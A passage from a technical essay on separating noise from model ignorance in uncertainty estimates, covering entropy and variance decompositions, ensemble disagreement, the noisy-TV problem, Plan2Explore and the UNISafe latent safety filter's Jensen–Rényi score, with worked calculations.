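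### Whether the prediction can have the right shape

Both formulas estimate the noise from the distributions the members predict. If no member can represent the true distribution, the formulas misattribute part of the error. *Position* gives the example of fitting straight lines to data that follow a curve. With enough data, every member finds the same best line and predicts the same wide errors around it. The formulas then estimate high noise and no ignorance, although a curved model would predict the data much better.

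A Gaussian prediction for the flip zone has a similar fault. Suppose each step turns the car 3.6 degrees left or right, give or take 0.1 degrees. A single Gaussian with the correct mean and variance has about 2.9 nats more entropy than the true two-peaked distribution, so the entropy formula greatly overstates the noise, although the variance formula gets it right. All members make the same mistake, so the ignorance term remains zero.

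The split is harder in models with latents, because different combinations of weights and latents can sometimes explain the same data. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) compared the splits from a common approximate training method and a slow but much more accurate sampling method. The approximately trained network reconstructed its training data well but still divided the uncertainty wrongly, so good predictions don't guarantee a good split. Depeweg and colleagues had already chosen their training objective partly because it seemed to separate noise from ignorance better, and they said this needed further study.

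### Whether the two parts stay apart

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest criticism of the entropy formula. The noise term is an average over what the model currently believes, so it depends on how much the model knows. Suppose a learner has no data and regards every probability of a left turn between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The formula attributes 72% of its uncertainty to noise and 28% to ignorance, although the learner has no grounds for assuming any noise.

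The error persists after some data have come in. If the steering at some spot works perfectly and the car always turns left, the same learner, after ten drives and exact Bayesian updating, gives a left turn a probability of 11/12. Its total uncertainty is 0.287 nats, of which the formula assigns 0.252 to noise and 0.035 to ignorance. But the true noise is zero, so the whole 0.287 is ignorance, which more drives would eventually remove. After 100 drives, the formula assigns 0.051 to noise and 0.004 to ignorance. A learner that started out expecting reliable steering would do better, so the split also depends on the initial assumptions. This error is a problem for a safety filter because the ignorance estimate is too low exactly where there are few recordings.

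Wimmer and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They increased the training set from 1% to 100% of two image collections and used two methods on each, one of them an ensemble of ten networks. The noise estimate fell in three of the four cases, even though the noise in the images did not change. When they showed the networks a kind of shape missing from the training data, the ensemble's noise and ignorance estimates both rose, while almost only the ignorance estimate rose with the other method.

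*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) explains that, with finite data, the noise and ignorance terms are only the model's estimates. The noise term estimates the entropy that would remain after infinitely many observations, which is the uncertainty that more data cannot remove. The ignorance term estimates how far the total uncertainty will fall before reaching that level. In tests with very simple models and exact Bayesian calculation, the errors in these estimates could be large when data were scarce, and shrank as data accumulated.

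Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. It is highest when a learner assigns probability one half to the hypothesis that the car certainly turns left and one half to the hypothesis that it certainly turns right. This learner has ruled out a random outcome, so it is less ignorant than one that treats every probability of a left turn as equally plausible. Mutual information also changes when beliefs shift but stay equally spread out. It is 0.039 bits for beliefs spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.043 bits for beliefs spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85.

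*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses the variance formula because it is supposed to avoid these problems. The formula does avoid the dependence on location, since the variance of the members' means is the same for both ranges, but it does not give complete ignorance the highest value. Evenly spread beliefs have a variance of 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the learner who is sure that the outcome is certain but does not know which outcome it is.

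Wimmer and colleagues set two requirements for a measure of ignorance that no formula can fully satisfy together. The measure must be highest when belief is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and, in the strict version of the other requirement, it must rise whenever belief spreads further around the same mean. Moving all the belief to the two ends, half at 0 and half at 1, spreads it further around the same mean of 0.5, so the measure would have to rise above its maximum. Part of their case against mutual information therefore rests on conflicting requirements. The conflict does not affect their point that the noise estimate depends on the model's knowledge.

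In practice, the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) computed the entropy split on ImageNet with twelve methods. The rank correlation between the noise and ignorance estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99. On a smaller image dataset, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

Noise and ignorance estimates should correlate somewhat, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a network knows less about them. To see how much of the correlation this could explain, Mucsányi and colleagues used a different decomposition to compare the networks' ignorance estimates with how much human labellers disagreed about each image. The correlation was at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and a score that measured how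 far an image's features lay from those of the training images. This distance score was also the best at detecting corrupted images, but its training in this benchmark included the type of corruption used in the test, and it lost its lead when the corruption was one level stronger.

Image labels differ from robot dynamics, so those correlations may not carry over to a world model. But they are a reason not to trust the ignorance term just because its formula subtracts the noise. If the two estimates had a rank correlation near 0.99 in the car's world, the flip zone and the corner would almost always rank in the same order, whichever estimate the filter used.

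### How defenders of the split reply

An inaccurate estimate can still be useful. In active learning, a program chooses which examples people should label next. Bickford Smith and colleagues compared two selection rules and found that choosing by mutual information produced better predictors than choosing by total uncertainty, even though mutual information was the worse estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall. They suggest that mutual information better reflects how much the next few examples will reveal about the weights. They recommend starting from the decision at hand and the loss function used to judge it, then deriving the measure of uncertainty from those. For example, squared error gives variance, and logarithmic loss gives entropy.

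Alamri and colleagues accept that starting point but want to keep the two terms. In their view, whether uncertainty counts as noise or ignorance depends on how someone intends to use a model. If they plan to pick one ensemble member at random, the disagreement between members is uncertainty about which model they will get, so it counts as ignorance. If they use the averaged prediction as a single model, the same disagreement becomes part of that model's entropy and counts as noise. Alamri and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in which Sale and colleagues defend the distinction and attribute its difficulties to the available mathematics.

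The ensembles in safety filters fit the first of these uses fairly well. The RSSM makes the predictions, and the ensemble beside it is meant to show how far predictions could differ after equally good training. It is reasonable to call the ensemble's disagreement ignorance, since that is what it is meant to measure. Whether the measurement is accurate is an empirical question, and Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that no uncertainty computed inside a model can replace a comparison with the outside world.

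### What "irreducible" is relative to

Textbooks divide predictive uncertainty into a reducible and an irreducible part. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a forecaster who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from too little data. More records should remove only the second kind of doubt. But which uncertainty is reducible depends on what is recorded and with which instruments.

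Engineers faced this question before machine learning researchers did. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) make the label depend on the modeller. They call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue that popular definitions in machine learning directly contradict each other. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that "reducible" has a definite meaning only after one has specified a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting data.

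In a world model, noise also depends on what the predictor can see. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (Ramesh, Kirsch et al., 2022) defines noise as the expected error of the best possible predictor for a given input. One of its test environments is a corridor of alternating blue and white tiles that ends in several blue tiles in a row. The agent sees only the tile it stands on. Even the best predictor cannot tell from the colour alone whether the tile after a blue one will be white or blue, so the corridor appears noisy. A predictor that also remembers how many tiles have gone by can predict the next colour with certainty.

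The split between noise and ignorance also depends on what the model has to predict. An agent's next observation may be fully determined while the sum of its future signals over many steps varies, because chance events and random actions accumulate. A longer prediction horizon can therefore add noise even if the environment doesn't change.

### Flips, friction and missing recordings

The steering flips are noise for any robot that has no sensor to show each flip before it chooses its action.

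Friction that varies from one drive to the next but stays constant during each drive acts like lasting wheel slip, so a model with a memory can soon account for it. Suppose that the differences in friction give the average turn per step a standard deviation of 0.7 degrees between drives, and that each step adds fresh random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Before the first turn, the variance of the prediction is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. After the model has observed k turns, the variance that friction still contributes is

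1 / (1/0.49 + k/0.25)

| Turns remembered | Variance from friction | Fresh variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

After twenty steps, or one second of driving, an ideal memory has removed almost all the uncertainty due to friction. A sensor that measured friction directly would do so before the first turn. A model that sees only the current position and heading would stay at 0.74 for the whole drive, no matter how many drives it had trained on.

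An ensemble trained on thousands of such drives will classify the initial 0.74 as noise, because every member has learned how friction varies between drives and so predicts the same distribution for the first turn. This is correct with respect to the training data, since another thousand drives would not narrow that prediction. It is still misleading for the robot, which could narrow the prediction with a second of careful driving. The two formulas count only uncertainty about the weights as ignorance. In an RSSM, the weights store what all drives have in common, while the memory h stores what the model has inferred about the current one. A filter used to decide whether to drive slowly for a moment to learn about the road needs an estimate of uncertainty about the hidden friction, which ensemble disagreement does not provide.

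Neither a memory of the current drive nor a friction sensor can make up for having no recordings of the corner. Young calls the uncertainty from such a gap mechanism-reducible, as opposed to sample-reducible uncertainty, which falls as more of the usual data come in. The boundary between the two is gradual, because a small share η of the usual recordings may come from the corner, and the amount of data needed then grows roughly as 1/η. If one drive in 10,000 passes through the corner, a training set of 4,000 drives will probably contain none, and doubling it will not help much.

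### What the encoder removes

In a latent world model, the ensemble usually receives the encoder's output instead of the camera image. A better camera or a longer memory therefore reduces noise only if the relevant information reaches the latent state. Suppose a wet road has a faint shine that would indicate its friction. If the encoder discards the shine because it barely affects the reconstruction loss, identical latent states will lead to different turns. Any predictor that works from those states must treat the difference as noise, even though the image contained the explanation. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the general point that the same source of uncertainty may be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. Here, retraining the encoder can change whether the uncertainty counts as noise or ignorance, even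 if the road, the camera and the recordings stay the same.

The encoder can hide ignorance in the same way. If it gives images from the unrecorded corner almost the same latent states as images of an ordinary road, every ensemble member receives a familiar input, so the members agree and may be confidently wrong. Adding members or replacing entropy with variance would not expose the problem, because every member would still start from the same misleading state. Such an ensemble estimates ignorance about how latent states change, but not about whether the encoder has represented the scene correctly.

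## Why disagreement stays high in noisy environments

Latent safety filters measure ignorance by ensemble disagreement, a method borrowed from research on exploration. An exploring agent looks for places its model hasn't learned, while a filter keeps a robot out of them. Both need a score that is high where data are missing and low where the world is merely random. Exploration researchers learned early on, from the noisy-TV problem, that such a score is hard to build.

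### The noisy TV

A simple way to make an agent explore is to reward it for prediction errors. The agent's model predicts the next observation, and the reward grows with the error. Once the model has learned to predict the observations in a place, the reward there disappears and the agent moves on.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) explains where rewarding an agent for prediction error fails. If a transition is random, even a perfect model keeps making errors, and the average reward equals the entropy of the transition. An agent that finds a television showing random images could collect rewards forever by watching it. A deterministic world can cause the same problem if the model is too weak to learn it or if the camera misses something that determines the outcome.

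The agent that never leaves the TV is a thought experiment. Burda and colleagues had not seen this happen in their experiments on games, so they built a test for it. An agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the farthest room. Agents with no other reward never found the goal. With an added reward for prediction errors, they typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel to a random image. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

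### Disagreement as a cure

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, proposed rewarding the agent for disagreement among several predictors. They used five networks with different starting weights and trained each on its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the recorded transitions. The reward was the variance of the five predictions.

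The predictors minimise squared error, so with enough examples each learns to predict the average of the possible next observations. In front of the TV, that average is a grey blur that never appears on the screen, and the prediction error stays high. But all five networks predict the same blur, so their disagreement should vanish.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in several random environments:

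- In Noisy MNIST, the agent sees a handwritten 0 or 1. A 0 always leads to another image of a 0, while a 1 leads to a random image of any digit from 2 to 9. The reward for prediction error stayed higher for the 1s even after training had converged. The reward for disagreement fell almost to zero for both digits.
- In the maze, the two kinds of agent did about equally well without a TV. With the TV, the agent that sought disagreement did better.
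- In Atari games with "sticky" actions, the game ignored the agent's choice half the time and repeated the previous action. The disagreement agent outperformed the earlier methods, though in Pong it started more slowly.

These results support the argument, but the conditions were favourable. Noisy MNIST has only one kind of random transition, and the predictors were trained on it repeatedly. In the maze and the Atari games, the networks predicted features from a fixed random network, whereas a world model's latent state changes as the model trains.

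### Plan2Explore

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, brought disagreement into latent world models. Their agent, Plan2Explore, trains an RSSM and, alongside it, an ensemble of K = 5 small networks. Each network takes the latent state s and the action a and predicts the features that the image encoder will extract from the next image, a list of 1,024 numbers. The networks look only one step ahead. They train on squared error, which amounts to predicting a Gaussian with a learned mean μₖ and a fixed variance. The score is the variance of the means:

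D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) × Σₖ ‖ μₖ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a) ‖²

where μ̄ is the average of the five means. Because the formula does not contain the next image, the agent can compute D for imagined states and plan a route to places it has never visited. A safety filter needs the same property, since it has to judge an action before the robot takes it.

Sekar and colleagues state that disagreement eventually falls to zero, given enough samples, even in random environments, because all the predictions converge to the mean. Pathak and colleagues give the same reason. Sekar and colleagues' experiments did not test this, because they used 20 standard simulated control tasks without added noise. On those tasks, a controller trained in Plan2Explore's world model, without any practice on the real task, scored 564 out of 1,000 on average. An agent that had explored by prediction error scored 489, and a Dreamer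 agent that had received the task's reward from the start scored 695.

### How fast disagreement falls

The claim is about a limit, while a filter works with a finite number of recordings. A short calculation shows how much this matters.

Take a place where the next latent state has a fixed mean plus noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. The training data contain n independent visits. Each ensemble member resamples the n outcomes and learns the average of its resample. An average of n outcomes has a variance of σ²/n, and resampling reproduces nearly that much variation between the members. Summed over the dimensions, the expected disagreement is about

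dσ²/n

This does tend to zero as n grows. But with σ = 1, d = 30 and n = 100, it is still 0.3. (The random latent that Seo and colleagues use for their car has 32 dimensions, so 30 is a realistic number.)

Now suppose the training data contain no visits to a quiet place, where the outcome has no noise. If the members' predictions there have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each dimension, the disagreement is 30 × 0.1² = 0.3, the same as in the noisy place that the robot has visited 100 times. The table compares more cases.

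| Visits to the noisy place | Disagreement there | Standard deviation between members, per dimension, that gives an unvisited quiet place the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

The number of dimensions cancels out only if the noise affects all of them. If a steering flip changes three of the 30 dimensions, the noisy place scores 0.03 after 100 visits, a tenth of the quiet place's score. A TV that fills the camera image probably changes most of the features, so it is a worse case than a steering flip.

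The predictors need examples for each combination of state and action, so the effective n is smaller than the total number of recorded passages through the flip zone. If all 3,000 passages counted toward every prediction, the disagreement would fall to 0.01. But if they are spread evenly over ten headings and three steering commands, each combination has only 100. A network also learns from similar combinations, so the effective n lies somewhere between 100 and 3,000. It is smaller for a network that overfits, because such a network averages over fewer examples.

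The disagreement of 0.3 in the noisy place is ignorance by the usual definition, not measurement error. A hundred noisy outcomes determine their average only to within about 0.1, and more data would narrow that range. But a filter should not penalize this kind of ignorance, because the model's estimate of the average is already within a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, and its predicted distribution can be almost exactly right. In the quiet place, the members are extrapolating, and they may all be wrong by much more than they differ.

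The formula also assumes that the members train on different resamples. Without resampling, noise can contribute less to disagreement. In the linear model from Young's analysis, members that train on identical data differ only through their starting weights. Noise in the data shifts all of their predictions by the same amount, so it adds nothing to their disagreement. This result may not hold for deep networks, which are not linear and usually train on the examples in different orders even when they share a dataset. Seo and colleagues train their members independently on one dataset, so dσ²/n gives only a rough scale for their ensemble's disagreement.

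Different orders can even produce a disagreement that never disappears. Suppose a member is a single number μ that moves a small fraction η of the way towards each new outcome. If η stays constant, μ never settles. It keeps fluctuating around the true mean with variance

ησ² / (2 − η)

With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, this is 0.005 per dimension, or 0.15 over 30 dimensions. Members that see the outcomes in different orders fluctuate separately, so their disagreement stays near 0.15 even after a million visits, as if there had been only 199. Gradually reducing the step size removes this floor, so low disagreement requires both enough samples and a training procedure that lets the averages settle.

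### Why a filter does not outgrow the problem

Slow convergence mainly wastes an exploring agent's time. The agent goes where disagreement is high, and its visits raise n and lower the disagreement until somewhere else becomes more attractive. It still spends too long in noisy places, because doubling the noise's standard deviation quadruples the number of visits needed to bring disagreement down to the same level.

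A filter lacks this correction. Seo and colleagues train their world model and ensemble on a fixed set of recordings, so n never changes. If the noisy place scores 0.3 at the end of training, it will keep that score for as long as the robot uses the filter.

Retraining on data from the robot's daily work may not help either. A filter that treats high disagreement as a hazard steers the robot away from the noisy place, so the new recordings will contain few visits to it. Meanwhile, the robot keeps visiting places the filter already accepts, so n rises there and their scores fall further. If engineers then lower the threshold to match the new data, the noisy place looks even more unusual. Bringing its score from 0.3 down to 0.03 would take 900 more visits, which the filter prevents. Seo and colleagues suggest that future work could use the uncertainty as a reward for collecting data, as an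 explorer does. That would mean deliberately sending the robot into uncertain places, with some other protection against accidents.

Conformal calibration does not separate the two places, because both have the same score of 0.3. It sets the threshold so that a chosen share of held-out recordings scores below it. If those recordings often pass through the noisy place, the threshold will end up above 0.3, and the filter will accept both the noisy place and the unvisited quiet one. If they rarely do, the threshold can end up below 0.3, and the filter will block both.

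### Further causes in a latent world model

The calculation so far is for predictors with a fixed target and a score that compares their means. In latent world models, the target often changes, and some scores compare something other than the means.

In Plan2Explore, the ensemble's target moves because the encoder keeps learning while the ensemble trains, so the same image produces different features later in training. Burda and colleagues list stability as one of three properties that features for exploration should have, along with compactness and sufficient information. Raw pixels and random features are stable, but learned features are not. They suggest that stability is one reason frozen random features worked surprisingly well in their experiments. A moving target also limits how much averaging helps. Features the encoder produced 10,000 updates ago are a poor guide to the current mean,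 so the predictors have to forget old examples. Their effective sample size then depends on how quickly the features change, and it stops growing with the number of visits.

When the target moves, ensemble members disagree if they have caught up to different degrees or have averaged over different noisy examples since the last change. If they all lag behind the target by the same amount, the lag adds prediction error but no disagreement.

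Seo and colleagues avoid the moving target by training the world model first and freezing it before they train the ensemble. One reason they give for not building an ensemble of RSSMs is that its members would have to learn from a shifting, noisy target. They also tried a shortcut from earlier work, which keeps several transition networks inside one world model and trains a randomly chosen one at each step. It produced weaker latent representations and less reliable uncertainty estimates than their separate ensemble.

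Even with the model frozen, the target is noisy if the ensemble has to predict the z that the encoder draws, because z varies even when the world does not. With an encoder standard deviation of 0.3, the draws add 30 × 0.3² / 100 = 0.027 to the disagreement after 100 visits. This is small next to 0.3, but it also occurs in perfectly predictable places. Using the mean of the encoder's distribution as the target would avoid it.

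Plan2Explore predicts encoder features, which involve no random draw. Sekar and colleagues also tried predicting the RSSM's deterministic part, its random part and both together, but the features worked best. They suspect this was because predicting 1,024 numbers required larger networks. The absence of sampling noise may also have helped, at least compared with the versions that predicted the random part, but they did not test this.

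A more serious error is to compare sampled next states instead of means. Suppose each member outputs a distribution, the program draws one next state from each, and the score is the variance of the draws. Its expected value is

dσ² + dσ²/n

The first term does not depend on n, so the argument that disagreement vanishes with enough data does not apply to this score. In the noisy place with 100 visits, the score is 30.3 instead of 0.3, and with unlimited data it would still be 30. The unvisited quiet place stays at 0.3 if the members there predict almost no noise, so the filter would rate the well-known place a hundred times as dangerous. The error is easy to make with an RSSM, which normally predicts by drawing z from the prior. It grows in longer predictions if each member continues from its own draws, because the predicted futures diverge even when the members are identical.

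Multiplying disagreement by another noisy quantity also favours noisy places. Ramesh and colleagues reward their agent with the prediction error times the variance of the ensemble's predictions. They point out that this product vanishes once the members converge to the same expectation, even if the error remains. After n visits, however, the error grows with σ² and the variance with σ²/n, so the product grows with σ⁴/n. Doubling the noise's standard deviation σ therefore multiplies the reward by 16, compared with 4 for the variance alone. The agent still succeeded in a test with random transitions and noisy observations, reaching the end of a sequence of 100 columns in all ten runs, although only one of ten actions was right at each step. The randomness was present all along the correct route, so it gave the agent little reason to stay in one place.

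### Measured cases

The size of the effect in practice is less certain than the arithmetic behind it. A direct test would place a known source of noise in a Dreamer-type agent's environment, count how often the agent visits it, and record the ensemble's disagreement there. Published experiments come close to this test in different ways.

The clearest numbers come from an agent without a latent world model. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested several exploration rewards in a simulated task in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill. They divided the car's possible states into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control. Whenever it set this control above zero, the car froze and the agent received random numbers instead of an observation.

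| Reward | Bins visited without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |

Disagreement was far more robust than prediction error, as Pathak and colleagues had argued, but it still lost a third of its coverage. Hou and colleagues conclude that rewards of this kind do eventually escape from noise, but only after wasting many samples, which fits a disagreement that falls in proportion to 1/n. Not all of the loss need come from attraction to the noise. The car stands still whenever the additional control is above zero, so an agent that sets it at random also loses time. The agent rewarded for learning progress faced the same handicap and lost 12%, which suggests that freezing explains only part of the ensemble's loss. The averages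 come from five runs per method. (Noise can also mislead agents designed to resist it. The reward in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), which subtracts a prediction of the noise, lost 60% in Hou and colleagues' test.)

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) studied a DreamerV3 agent in small grid worlds. One world had harmless walls that moved at random. An agent rewarded for information gain kept watching these walls, stayed near its starting corner and rarely visited the goal, although its observations varied widely. The same reward worked well in deterministic worlds.

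The agent did not use an ensemble, so this result does not test whether ensemble disagreement would have fallen. Its reward was the KL divergence from posterior to prior, computed after the new image arrived. As with the steering flips, this divergence stays positive for any random event that z records, however well the model has learned the odds. Mantiuk and colleagues call the reward information gain, but it measures how much the image revealed about the current state, not about the model's weights. Their result is therefore the noisy-TV problem in its original form, inside a Dreamer agent.

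Their simpler agent, which kept a table of counts instead of a neural network, is more relevant to the question. Its reward was the expected change in its predictions after one more observation, which shrinks as the counts rise. Over 10,000 steps it explored more thoroughly than agents with other rewards. But it kept returning to slippery ice, where its next position was random. The reward there would eventually have vanished, but it was still large enough to draw the agent back, and the agent died many times by sliding into lava.

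*Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) reports a counterexample in which a Dreamer-type agent had to evade several predators that switched strategies at random. An ensemble of priors was meant to identify which imagined futures deserved attention, but its members collapsed to nearly identical predictions, so disagreement was low despite the noise. Low disagreement would be desirable if the members had learned the predators' odds and still disagreed about unfamiliar situations. If they agree everywhere, a filter cannot use disagreement to detect missing data. The paper treats the collapse as a failure and calls for architectures that represent ignorance directly.

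None of these studies measured Plan2Explore's disagreement at a known source of noise as the number of visits grew. They do show that noise can distract exploring agents for a long time, and that disagreement reduces the problem without removing it. How much noise inflates the score in a particular latent safety filter depends on n, the number of noisy dimensions and training details.

### Total or epistemic?

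Papers disagree about what to call the variance of the means. Sekar and colleagues present it as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Seo and colleagues use the same quantity as a baseline for their own filter, name it "TotalUncertainty" and object that it does not isolate the noise. (In their tests, a filter with this score was overly conservative.)

By the law of total variance, Sekar and colleagues have the better name, since the variance of the means is only the ignorance term.

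Sekar and colleagues' derivation shows how the other name could arise. It starts from information gain, the ignorance term of the entropy formula. Every member has the same fixed variance, so the noise term is the same for all states and actions. Maximising information gain is therefore equivalent to maximising the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is the total uncertainty. Within that model, total and epistemic uncertainty differ only by a constant, so they rank all states and actions in the same order. The entropy has no convenient formula, so Sekar and colleagues replace it with the variance of the members' means.

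The real noise is not constant, however. Sekar and colleagues say that where it varies, their score measures the information gained about the mean. It does respond to uncertainty about the mean, but it does not measure the information correctly. For an ideal learner whose uncertainty about the mean has variance v, one more observation with noise variance σ² yields

½ ln(1 + v/σ²)

nats per dimension. In the noisy place after 100 visits, v is 0.01 and σ² is 1, which gives 0.005 nats per dimension, or 0.15 nats over 30 dimensions. Suppose the quiet place also has v = 0.01 but a tiny noise variance of 0.0001. One observation there yields 2.3 nats per dimension, or 69 in total. The variance of the means is 0.3 in both places, although a visit to the quiet one would teach the learner more than 400 times as much.

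Seo and colleagues are therefore right that, with finite data, a high disagreement score can come from noise, and that the score alone is not enough to tell whether it did. Their name for the score is also literally correct for programs that compare sampled next states, because the variance of those samples is the total variance. Telling noise from model ignorance requires an estimate of σ² for each state and action, which Plan2Explore's predictors cannot provide because their variance is fixed.

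## Comparing whole predicted distributions instead of their means

Plan2Explore's score leaves out the noise around each predicted mean. In UNISafe, the safety filter by Seo and colleagues, each ensemble member also predicts a variance, and the score compares the whole distributions. Two predictions whose means differ by 1 then count as disagreeing if both distributions are narrow, but as nearly agreeing if both are very wide.

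### How UNISafe computes its score

The procedure has four steps.

1. Seo and colleagues train an RSSM on the recordings and freeze it.
2. They run the recordings through its encoder, which gives a list of latent states, actions and next latent states.
3. They train K small networks on this list, each from its own random starting weights. For a state and action, network k predicts a Gaussian over the next latent state, with mean μₖ and a separate variance for each dimension. The variances form the diagonal matrix Σₖ.
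4. For each imagined transition, they compute the Jensen–Rényi divergence (JRD) of the K Gaussians.

K is 10 for the simulated car and 5 for the robot-arm tasks. In one dimension, the training loss is (s′ − μ)²/σ² + ln σ², where s′ is the recorded next state. An error raises the loss more when the predicted variance is small, and the logarithm keeps the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. With plenty of data, σ² approaches the noise variance plus any squared error that the network is too weak to remove.

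The JRD is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members, the same subtraction as in mutual information. With ordinary Shannon entropy, the first of these terms has no exact formula, because the average of several Gaussians is not a Gaussian. UNISafe uses Rényi entropy of order 2, which is −ln ∫ p(x)² dx. Squaring the average gives a sum of products of two Gaussians, and the integral of each product has a simple formula. The result is

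JRD = −ln[ (1/K²) Σᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ ] + (1/K) Σᵢ ln Dᵢᵢ

Dᵢⱼ = |Σᵢ + Σⱼ|^(−1/2) × exp( −½ (μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ (Σᵢ + Σⱼ)⁻¹ (μᵢ − μⱼ) )

Dᵢⱼ measures how much the predictions of members i and j overlap. The sum over i and j covers all K² pairs, including each member paired with itself. The bars denote the determinant, which for a diagonal matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. The exponent is −½ times the sum, over all dimensions, of the squared difference between the two means divided by the sum of the two variances.

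### The effect of the predicted variance

Take two members in one dimension with the same variance σ² and means Δ apart. Each member's overlap with itself is 1/√(2σ²), and their overlap with each other is smaller by a factor of exp(−Δ²/4σ²). The common factor cancels, which leaves

JRD = −ln[ (1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²)) / 2 ]

For Δ = 1, the score is 0.693 at σ = 0.1, 0.117 at σ = 1 and 0.031 at σ = 2. The variance of the means is the same in all three cases.

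If the means differ by much less than σ, the JRD is approximately v/(2σ²) per dimension, where v is the variance of the members' means. In a place with n recorded visits, v is about σ²/n, so the score is about 1/(2n) per dimension. Because σ² cancels, a noisy place scores about the same as a quiet one with equally many visits, which is the property a filter needs.

The two places from the Plan2Explore calculation, a noisy one visited 100 times and a quiet one never visited, illustrate the benefit and the limit of comparing whole distributions. The table assumes ten members, 30 dimensions and a squared distance of 0.6 between every pair of means.

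| Standard deviation the members predict, per dimension | Variance of the means | JRD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.015 |

The noisy place after 100 visits has σ = 1 and scores 0.13. If the members predict σ = 0.1 in the unvisited quiet place, it scores 2.30, and a threshold between the two scores separates the places. But the members have no data there, so nothing ensures that they predict a small variance. If they predict σ = 1, the two places are again indistinguishable. If they predict σ = 3, the unvisited place appears more familiar than the noisy one.

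### Earlier use in exploration

Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, wanted an agent to seek the transitions that would teach it most about its environment. They showed that the expected information gain equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the possible models' predictions, the Shannon-entropy version of the Jensen–Rényi divergence (JRD). *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same result for ensembles of Gaussian predictors. For continuous states, Shyam and colleagues used order-2 Rényi entropy to get an exact formula. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) added this order-2 JRD to a controller's objective so that the controller explored while pursuing its task.

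Shyam and colleagues tested the discrete version on a chain of 50 states, where the agent could step left or right and about half the states swapped the two actions. Their agent had tried every transition after about 15 episodes, while two other exploration methods had covered 40% of them after 60 episodes. When the leftmost state became a random trap, the agent still explored the chain, but more slowly.

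The continuous tests are weaker evidence that the JRD copes with noise. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent explored faster than a variant rewarded for the variance of sampled trajectories, which mixes noise with ignorance. However, the added noise had the same distribution everywhere, so no part of the maze was noisier than the rest. The score also barely reflected predicted differences in noise, because Shyam and colleagues moved every predicted variance 90% of the way to a fixed upper bound before computing it. With a bound of 1, predicted variances of 0.01 and 1 become 0.901 and 1. A hundredfold difference in noise shrinks to 11%, and the score behaves much like the variance of the means.

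They made this adjustment because an agent in a nearly deterministic environment could waste time on tiny differences between very narrow predictions. The same problem can affect a filter. UNISafe's RSSMs have a memory h of 512 numbers. If two members' means differ by only a fifth of σ in each of 512 dimensions, the JRD is 0.687, which is 99% of its maximum for two members.

The score's maximum is ln K for K members, as for mutual information, or 2.30 for ten members. The score reaches this maximum when the members' predictions are equally wide and do not overlap, and moving them further apart doesn't raise it. A threshold below ln K still works, but once several unfamiliar actions reach the maximum, the score can't show which is the least unfamiliar.

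### Ignorance hidden by noise

Large noise can hide ignorance that matters for safety. Suppose two members predict a car's position with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and their means are 1 metre apart. The JRD is 0.031, less than 5% of its maximum. If an obstacle begins halfway between the two means, the chance of a collision is 40% under one member and 60% under the other. If it begins 4 metres beyond the nearer mean, the chances are 2.3% and 0.6%. The two distributions are similar overall, but whether the second case meets a filter's 1% limit on collisions depends on which member is right.

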